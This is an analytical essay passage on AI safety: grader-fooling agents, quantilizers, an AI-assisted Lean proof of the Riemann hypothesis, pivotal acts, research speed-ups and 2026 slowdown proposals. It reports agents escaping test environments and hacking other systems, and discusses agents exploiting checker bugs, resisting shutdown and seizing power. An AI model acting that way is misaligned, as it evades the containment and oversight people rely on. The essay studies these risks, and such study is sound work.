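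Capping the score limits the size of the errors, but it can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to care about the size of a gain or loss beyond the cap. That would be a serious flaw in an agent that could crash the market.

The analysis so far leaves out hidden harm that gets worse as the score rises. In the trading example at the start, the highest-scoring action was a market crash, so selecting hardest for the score did far worse than choosing at random. Strong selection becomes disastrous only if the high scores come from something harmful, whereas random noise just makes it useless.

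### Building an agent that searches for flaws

High scores are more likely to come from something harmful if the AI is looking for ways to fool whoever assigns them. Turner argued in 2022 that many alignment proposals build this kind of AI. One part proposes plans, another grades them, and the first part's only aim is to find the plans that the grader rates highest. Designers then try to make the grader impossible to fool. Turner thinks this is hopeless when the set of plans is large enough, and that the mistake is to build an AI that searches for the grader's flaws in the first place.

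He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about those things, or one who cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The two children act alike while they are young. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates any plan that involves him a little higher. The second child starts spending time near the gym and works less. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, and eventually some argument or trick that makes her give the highest possible rating to nearly anything. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks, because fooling his mother is not one of his goals.

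Turner objects to an agent whose goal is a high rating, not to every use of ratings. People could use ratings in training to produce an agent that cares about the real task. He also noticed that the problem looks just as bad for simple goals, such as planting flowers or making diamonds, as for human values. This suggests to him that the design is at fault, not the difficulty of describing what people want.

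The p/(p + f) formula depends on the same distinction, because it assumes that no one has chosen the plans for their ability to pass the check. Suppose that a million plans include 10,000 good ones that each score 9 out of 10, one bad one that the grader mistakenly scores 10, and the rest, which score below 9. An agent that picks at random from the plans scoring at least 9 gets the bad one about once in 10,000 tries. With the same plans and grader, an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan gets the bad one every time.

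A quantilizer behaves like the random picker if q is 1% and like the maximizer if q is one in a million. The danger therefore requires both strong selection and an error in the proxy. The bad plan does little damage when selection is mild, and strong selection would be fine if the bad plan weren't there.

Turner doubted that quantilizing would fix the design. He asked what the base distribution and cut-off would be, and whether, with a uniform distribution over all plans, any cut-off would select mostly plans that really make diamonds. Using human plans as the base distribution partly answers him, because few people design plans to fool a particular grader. This answer gets weaker as the top fraction q shrinks, because even very rare deceptive plans can then fill it.

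He prefers an agent that values the task itself, but this moves the difficulty from the grader to the training. Somebody still has to find out whether training has produced the first kind of child or the second, and the two behave the same way while they are young.

### Ngo's list of tasks

Richard Ngo thought that Wentworth's argument proved too much. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks:

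- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same form for every item, but it is clearly wrong for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo thought it was very probably wrong for the poem too, and guessed that it was wrong for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer so different from chess that training an AI to do it would produce a misaligned agent.

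The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a large company is also hard, but it isn't isolated. Ngo asked why the limit should be there rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard, and DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows. A program that was merely very good at trading shares might make a billion dollars. But a company that has to sell a real product against strong competitors needs an AI that can outwit people, and such an AI could also outwit its makers.

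AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared solving a problem directly with seeking power first. A chess program sticks to playing chess because its designers could describe the whole space of moves and let it search only that space. A person who had to win a chess game by any means would get hold of the program Stockfish rather than study openings. A powerful general AI told to be the best at chess might decide to gather resources and eliminate its opponents. He thought that an agent solves a problem directly if it already has enough resources and can see how to do it, but that seeking power first is easier for most things worth doing.

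Other commenters made the same point about powerful systems. Ruby thought that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer might drug the grandmaster or armour its own servers so that nobody could switch it off. Ngo agreed that such a system would be dangerous with almost any task, and said that we therefore learn very little about the tasks by considering it. He wanted to know how much the *first* AI able to do each task would have to resemble an independent agent. Evolution selected people strongly for pursuing goals in the world, and they took over the planet long before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI might develop these abilities in the opposite order and be far better at science than at seizing power.

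Garrett Baker, another commenter, proposed the most practical test, under which people can use an AI safely if they can either state the goal completely for everything the AI can consider or verify that its proposals have no disastrous effects. Chess meets the first condition, and a mathematical proof meets the second. A plan for curing cancer might pass if it came from a specialized system that considers only molecules, but not if it came from a general system that also models hospitals and governments.

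### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nearly five years later, there was a real case of the third task on Ngo's list. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, the language also used to check the Navier–Stokes result. There is no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

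A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks. Experts had examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof.

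This is the best example so far of Steinhardt's combined checks, and it also shows that JBlack's worry was reasonable. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people soon found several in Lean's central checker and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of proving it. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

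Adding checkers helps only if their bugs differ, and a flaw in Lean's underlying logic would affect them all. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. People ran this checker and another of the same kind on an exported copy of Alpöge's proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not run. For this problem, f is now so small that the rarity of correct proofs hardly matters.

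Random sampling from human mathematicians' work would essentially never produce this proof, so a quantilizer's bound on harm would be too loose to guarantee anything. The result is still correct, and nobody has had to trust Claude's motives to know that. When a task has a sound verifier, the strength of the search alone is no reason to doubt the answer.

Ngo's guess looks right in the sense that an AI helped to prove the hypothesis without a catastrophe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to work on the same problem. Alpöge and Claude found a direct route with far less computation, which also fits Mowshowitz's view that an agent has no need to seek power if it has enough resources and can see a path to its goal.

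The proof is weaker evidence about how independent an AI has to be. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Earlier, after an Anthropic employee challenged Claude to attack the hypothesis, Anthropic reported progress on a related problem but no proof. A person therefore supplied some of the long-range direction that Ngo hoped an AI could do without. Claude is also a general model with extensive knowledge of people and computers, not the shallow theorem prover that Yudkowsky thought might be safe.

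Yudkowsky took the result as a warning. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes him calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also gives the opposite reading, that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. That would be the uneven development Ngo hoped for. We can't tell which reading is right from the proof alone, because it is evidence of the system's mathematical ability and very little evidence of how good it would be at taking power.

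### Agents that left their test environments

Other events in 2026 are less reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in a December report on European plans to investigate the two companies. A test environment is supposed to isolate an agent from the world, much as a chessboard isolates a chess program, but these environments failed to do so.

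This weakens the part of DaemonicSigil's answer that depends on the task. The Riemann hypothesis is isolated from the real world, but an agent working on it may not be, since it runs on a real computer and may have tools that reach other machines. It might be able to break into another system to get more computing power or copy someone else's answer, so Baker's test has to cover everything the agent can do during the search, not just its final answer.

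A proof checker such as Lean examines only the proof an agent submits. It would accept a correct proof even if the agent had broken into a hundred computers to produce it. The checker's error rate f therefore does not measure the harm an agent does while it works. To limit that harm, people need a second safeguard, such as a machine with no network connection or a monitor that can stop the agent, and must estimate its failure rate separately.

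## Whether great benefit needs a pivotal act

Few of the things people want from AI require a search as hard as finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most research, medicine and administration consists of tasks that a competent person would do well with enough time. An AI could help millions of people with such tasks without ever producing something a careful human would produce only once in a billion tries. If those contributions could together transform the world, the quantilizer argument might be right about pivotal acts and still rule out little of what people hope for.

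### What mild selection can achieve

If the quality of people's work is normally distributed and the proxy measures it perfectly, a 0.1-quantilizer produces work that averages 1.75 standard deviations above the human mean, which about one human attempt in 25 matches or beats. This takes 3.3 bits of selection. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁹ uses 29 bits and averages about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, so nearly nine times as many bits yield only three and a half times the improvement. Mild selection therefore works well when value rises gradually with quality, but badly for a pivotal act, where falling just short is worth almost nothing.

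The guarantee can also hold over many mild selections. Suppose that a careful person has a 1 in 10¹² chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, whatever happened in earlier tasks. A 0.1-quantilizer then has at most a 0.001% chance of causing one over a million tasks, and at most 1% over a billion, compared with 0.1% for people doing the same billion tasks. As with selection in steps, this works only if the harm adds up task by task. A million copies that share a flaw or work together could do damage that nobody would predict from single tasks.

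### AI services and normal technology

Drexler developed the idea of many limited systems in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become able to do nearly everything through a growing collection of services, without any single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. For a railway plan, for example, one service might propose routes, another estimate costs and a third look for flaws, while people choose among the results. Some services would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without one system improving itself.

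The main doubt about this picture is whether people would keep the services separate. Someone in a hurry can connect the planner to the purchasing system and remove the human who approves each step. OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof partly fits Drexler's description because the agents worked on a bounded problem and people decided what to do with the answer. But the agents were copies of a general model, not specialists.

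Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect large benefits from AI but over a longer period. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without a decisive moment. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organizations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society resilient through many separate defences, and distrust policies that would keep AI under the control of a few people or organizations.

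They also doubted that AI would greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can go far beyond people in at least one intellectual field. However, the delays they describe matter least in mathematics, since people can use a proof without running a clinical trial or rebuilding a factory.

Neither view requires an output with a tiny base probability. If adoption is slow, people also have time to notice harm and respond, which a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't account for. But both views assume that no single actor can do irreversible damage in the meantime, which Yudkowsky denies.

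### Pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that the world has to change course and that no weak pivotal act exists. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he separates the outcome from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can shut down any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part of it.

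Critch thinks a process is safer than a single act because it changes the world piece by piece, and he also thinks it is easier. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and carry out their own plan. Critch claims only that a process is more practical, not that it will succeed.

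Spreading a change over many actors also spreads it over time, which can make an improbable outcome likely. Suppose that twenty institutions must each take some step, that each has a 25% chance of doing so in any year, and that nobody reverses a step. The chance that all twenty act in the first year is about one in a trillion, or 40 bits. Within ten years it is 31%, and within twenty it is 94%. Within about two years, which is Yudkowsky's timetable, it is only one in 15 million. Much of the disagreement about pivotal processes is therefore about how much time is available.

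Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. One commenter read him as suggesting that every practical route to a pivotal outcome may include something politically unacceptable.

Two other commenters argued about whether the emitters' control system could be secure. One pointed out that engineers can already make simple machines very hard to hack, with fixed code, few inputs and several computers that vote on each decision. The other answered that a system able to recognize a rogue AI would have to interpret complicated data and accept updates, which would make it vulnerable. The first commenter did not know how such a system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, and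 noted that a false alarm might mean firing what amounts to a missile at another country.

These objections are strong against the immune system but weaker against pivotal processes in general. Shared safety standards or inspections of large data centres would not need pulse emitters. Yudkowsky's demand for detail still applies, because someone has to explain how these measures would stop an actor who ignores them.

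### Christiano and Kosoy on alignment research

In a June 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano wrote that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without any single contribution being decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and take up opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise use to grow. For example, if ordinary AI systems have already found and fixed most software flaws, a rogue AI has fewer to exploit.

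Christiano expected the first transformative systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects alongside many people. He saw little reason to think that AI would improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to other research, including alignment. He also argued that people could check an AI's alignment work, because in nearly every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it.

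Vanessa Kosoy reached a related conclusion in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo. She and Yudkowsky agreed that people can usefully work on alignment now, but that trying to perform a pivotal act directly is unproductive. She inferred that some range of AI ability must be enough for superhuman alignment research but not for a pivotal act. She did not know how wide that range is, and thought AI might pass through it very quickly.

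Kosoy also noted that many safety methods, including quantilization, give up some ability in exchange for safety. An AI strong enough to cause a disaster may therefore be too weak to perform a pivotal act once it has safeguards. A less demanding goal, such as useful alignment research, allows more safeguards.

Another commenter suggested measuring how much existential risk each safety method adds per additional bit of optimization, much as investors compare risk with return. For a quantilizer, the harm bound doubles with each bit, so early bits add far less to it than later ones. With d = 10⁻⁹, the eighth bit adds about one in eight million to the bound, while the 29th adds 27 percentage points. The same commenter thought even a narrow theorem prover might be worth having, because researchers avoid promising ideas that depend on statements they expect to be hard to prove.

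### The careless rival

Yudkowsky and his colleagues can accept that small contributions are valuable and still think they will not be enough. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, argued in 2022 that AGI will destroy the world by default. In his view, various deliberate actions could prevent this, but no smooth process leads to a good future without one.

Suppose, as before, that five actors each have a 10% chance per year of destroying the world, and that modest AI helps researchers develop safety methods that cut this to 0.1%. If all five use the methods, the world's chance of surviving ten years rises from 0.5% to 95%. If one ignores them, the chance is only 33.5%. Making the other four even safer can add just over one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the fifth. Raising the chance much further requires that actor to adopt the methods or somebody to stop it.

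Alignment research may also give little benefit until it passes some threshold. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that nearly all the difficulty lies in making an AI less than certain to kill everyone. He expected that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If so, many small advances might barely change the risk until the last few, and it would be hard to tell beforehand whether they would eventually reduce it.

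The AI that helps with this research may itself be dangerous, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave Ngo. Dickens (2025) also argues, in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting they do not expect to solve it themselves. They do not know how hard the problem is, and they intend to use a method nobody has ever used for anything. This objection does not depend on any particular theory of how AI fails.

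Christiano's point that checking is easier than invention is the best reply, but checking may still not be reliable enough. Suppose one in a thousand AI-written alignment proposals would work, and reviewers accept all the working ones and one in a hundred of the rest. About 91% of the accepted proposals would then be wrong. In most engineering, tests would soon expose the bad ones, but an alignment method might pass every test on weak systems and fail on the first system strong enough to resist correction. Still, much alignment research is about systems that people can test now, and Christiano's argument works well for that research.

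The counter-reply therefore seriously challenges the hope that modest AI will be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but it does much less to weaken the claim that modest AI can do great good. A cure for malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, even if someone else later built a dangerous AI.

### Adding up many small gains

A simple formula shows how much faster research becomes when AI speeds up only part of it. Let a be the share of research time that AI affects, and suppose that this part becomes ten times faster. A year of work then takes 1 − a years for the unaffected part and a/10 years for the rest, so the total speed-up is

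1 / (1 − a + a/10).

Computer engineers call the general version Amdahl's law. The table includes other speeds for comparison.

| Share of research affected (a) | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI affects half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. It usually helps more to extend AI to the slow remaining tasks than to make it better at tasks it already does quickly. (The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. A laboratory that runs them side by side may gain more or less.)

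A fivefold speed-up would transform science, but it amounts to only about 2.4 bits and doesn't require anyone to select a one-in-a-billion action. The earlier community of a million scientists has a 9.5% chance of making some discovery in a year and a 63% chance in ten years. If everyone works 5.3 times as fast, those chances rise to 41% and 99.5%.

Faster alignment research does not protect the world if dangerous research speeds up equally. Suppose that, at today's speed, alignment needs 20 more years of work and dangerous AI needs ten. If AI makes both kinds of research 5.3 times as fast, dangerous AI still arrives first, after 1.9 years, while alignment takes 3.8. If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of 5.3 but other AI research by only 1.8, alignment is ready after 3.8 years and dangerous AI arrives after about 5.5. If those two factors are swapped, dangerous AI arrives about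 nine years before alignment is ready.

Even an equal speed-up shortens the delay people would need to arrange. At today's speed, they would have to hold back dangerous AI for ten years to let alignment catch up. With both kinds of research 5.3 times as fast, 1.9 years would be enough, if alignment research could continue in the meantime.

### What AI did for research in 2026

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. If they work 45 hours a week and now do what used to take 52 hours, they are about 16% faster. The formula gives the same speedup if AI makes 15% of their work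 ten times faster.

Saving time has moved the delay to a later stage, where many of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also spent a lot of time checking AI outputs and reported a shift towards safer questions. That shift is a problem for the view that many ordinary contributions add up to breakthroughs, since the contributions may cluster around what people already know. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

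José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread to new hosts. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, he described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist system in 2024, before the team had published. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the team's answer ranked first. An idea that surprised biologists was evidently a fairly likely output for this system. But one success doesn't show how often the system's first choice is right, and somebody would still have had to do the experiments.

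Two studies of how scientists use chatbots suggest that much of the help is with routine work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, as reported in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. By the formula, this pattern of use would limit the total gain.

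OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists success rates from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

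How much an agent speeds up research depends on checking time as well as its success rate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task alone if the agent has failed. At October's success rate of 46%, this takes about 2.1 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.4 times. At March's rate, the speed-up is under 1.1 times. If checking takes longer than about 83 minutes, working without the agent is faster, even at October's rate. However, researchers can run several agents at once, and for more than two thirds of them, the daily peak averaged at least four agents.

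The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding tool had helped produce important ideas for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

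METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic using internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The formula gives a rate of 1.9 if AI makes slightly more than half of research ten times faster, although benchmark scores need not rise in proportion to the research behind them.

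Worryingly, AI may be speeding up the development of more powerful AI more than it is speeding up science. By the rough calculation above, reports from scientists in general imply gains of around 16%, while one leading AI company may be progressing nearly twice as fast as before. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes from people's estimates of their own time and the second from test scores.

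### Whether these systems are still modest

A competent researcher has a high chance, often above one half, of succeeding at a task that takes them a few hours. An accurate imitation of the researcher could do the same task with little or no selection. By that standard, most of what OpenAI's agents do is modest work. This supports the reply to premise 1, because people find large amounts of such work valuable. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

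Although the tasks are modest, the systems that do them are general models that companies have trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and nobody has capped their density ratio relative to careful humans. Closely related models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some agents escaped their test environments. The gains of 2026 are therefore good evidence that ordinary contributions are worth having, but only indirect evidence that a quantilizer could supply them. Someone would still have to train a model to imitate researchers well enough to be useful without learning dangerous habits.

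METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to Kosoy's idea of a middle range. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. Those models already helped a lot with research. But METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, AI had reached the useful part of the range and may not have been far from its end.

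The end may be hard to recognize when it comes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Brinsa (2026) describes a case in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* where much can depend on a small difference. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, just short of double.

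### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to develop AI more slowly doesn't require any AI to produce an improbable output. It could also deal with the careless rival, if that rival joins or the others can make it comply. By late 2026 the leading companies were calling for something like this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down that month. More specific proposals followed on 30 November.

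OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal commits nobody until other laboratories accept it, and the laboratories would first have to agree on what to measure.

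Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay within the limit while its agents became much better at finding and carrying out plans.

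On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has also committed to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. None of this yet obliges any country or company to limit what it builds. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

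Only Anthropic announced an immediate change to its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. These steps bind no other company, and smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic. Earlier in November, the organizers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety had pointed out that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

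If AI made alignment research 5.3 times as fast, six weeks would be worth about seven months of work at today's speed. But the delay helps alignment catch up only to the extent that it holds back dangerous AI, and other laboratories can keep training. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, while alignment in the earlier example needed 1.9 years to catch up.
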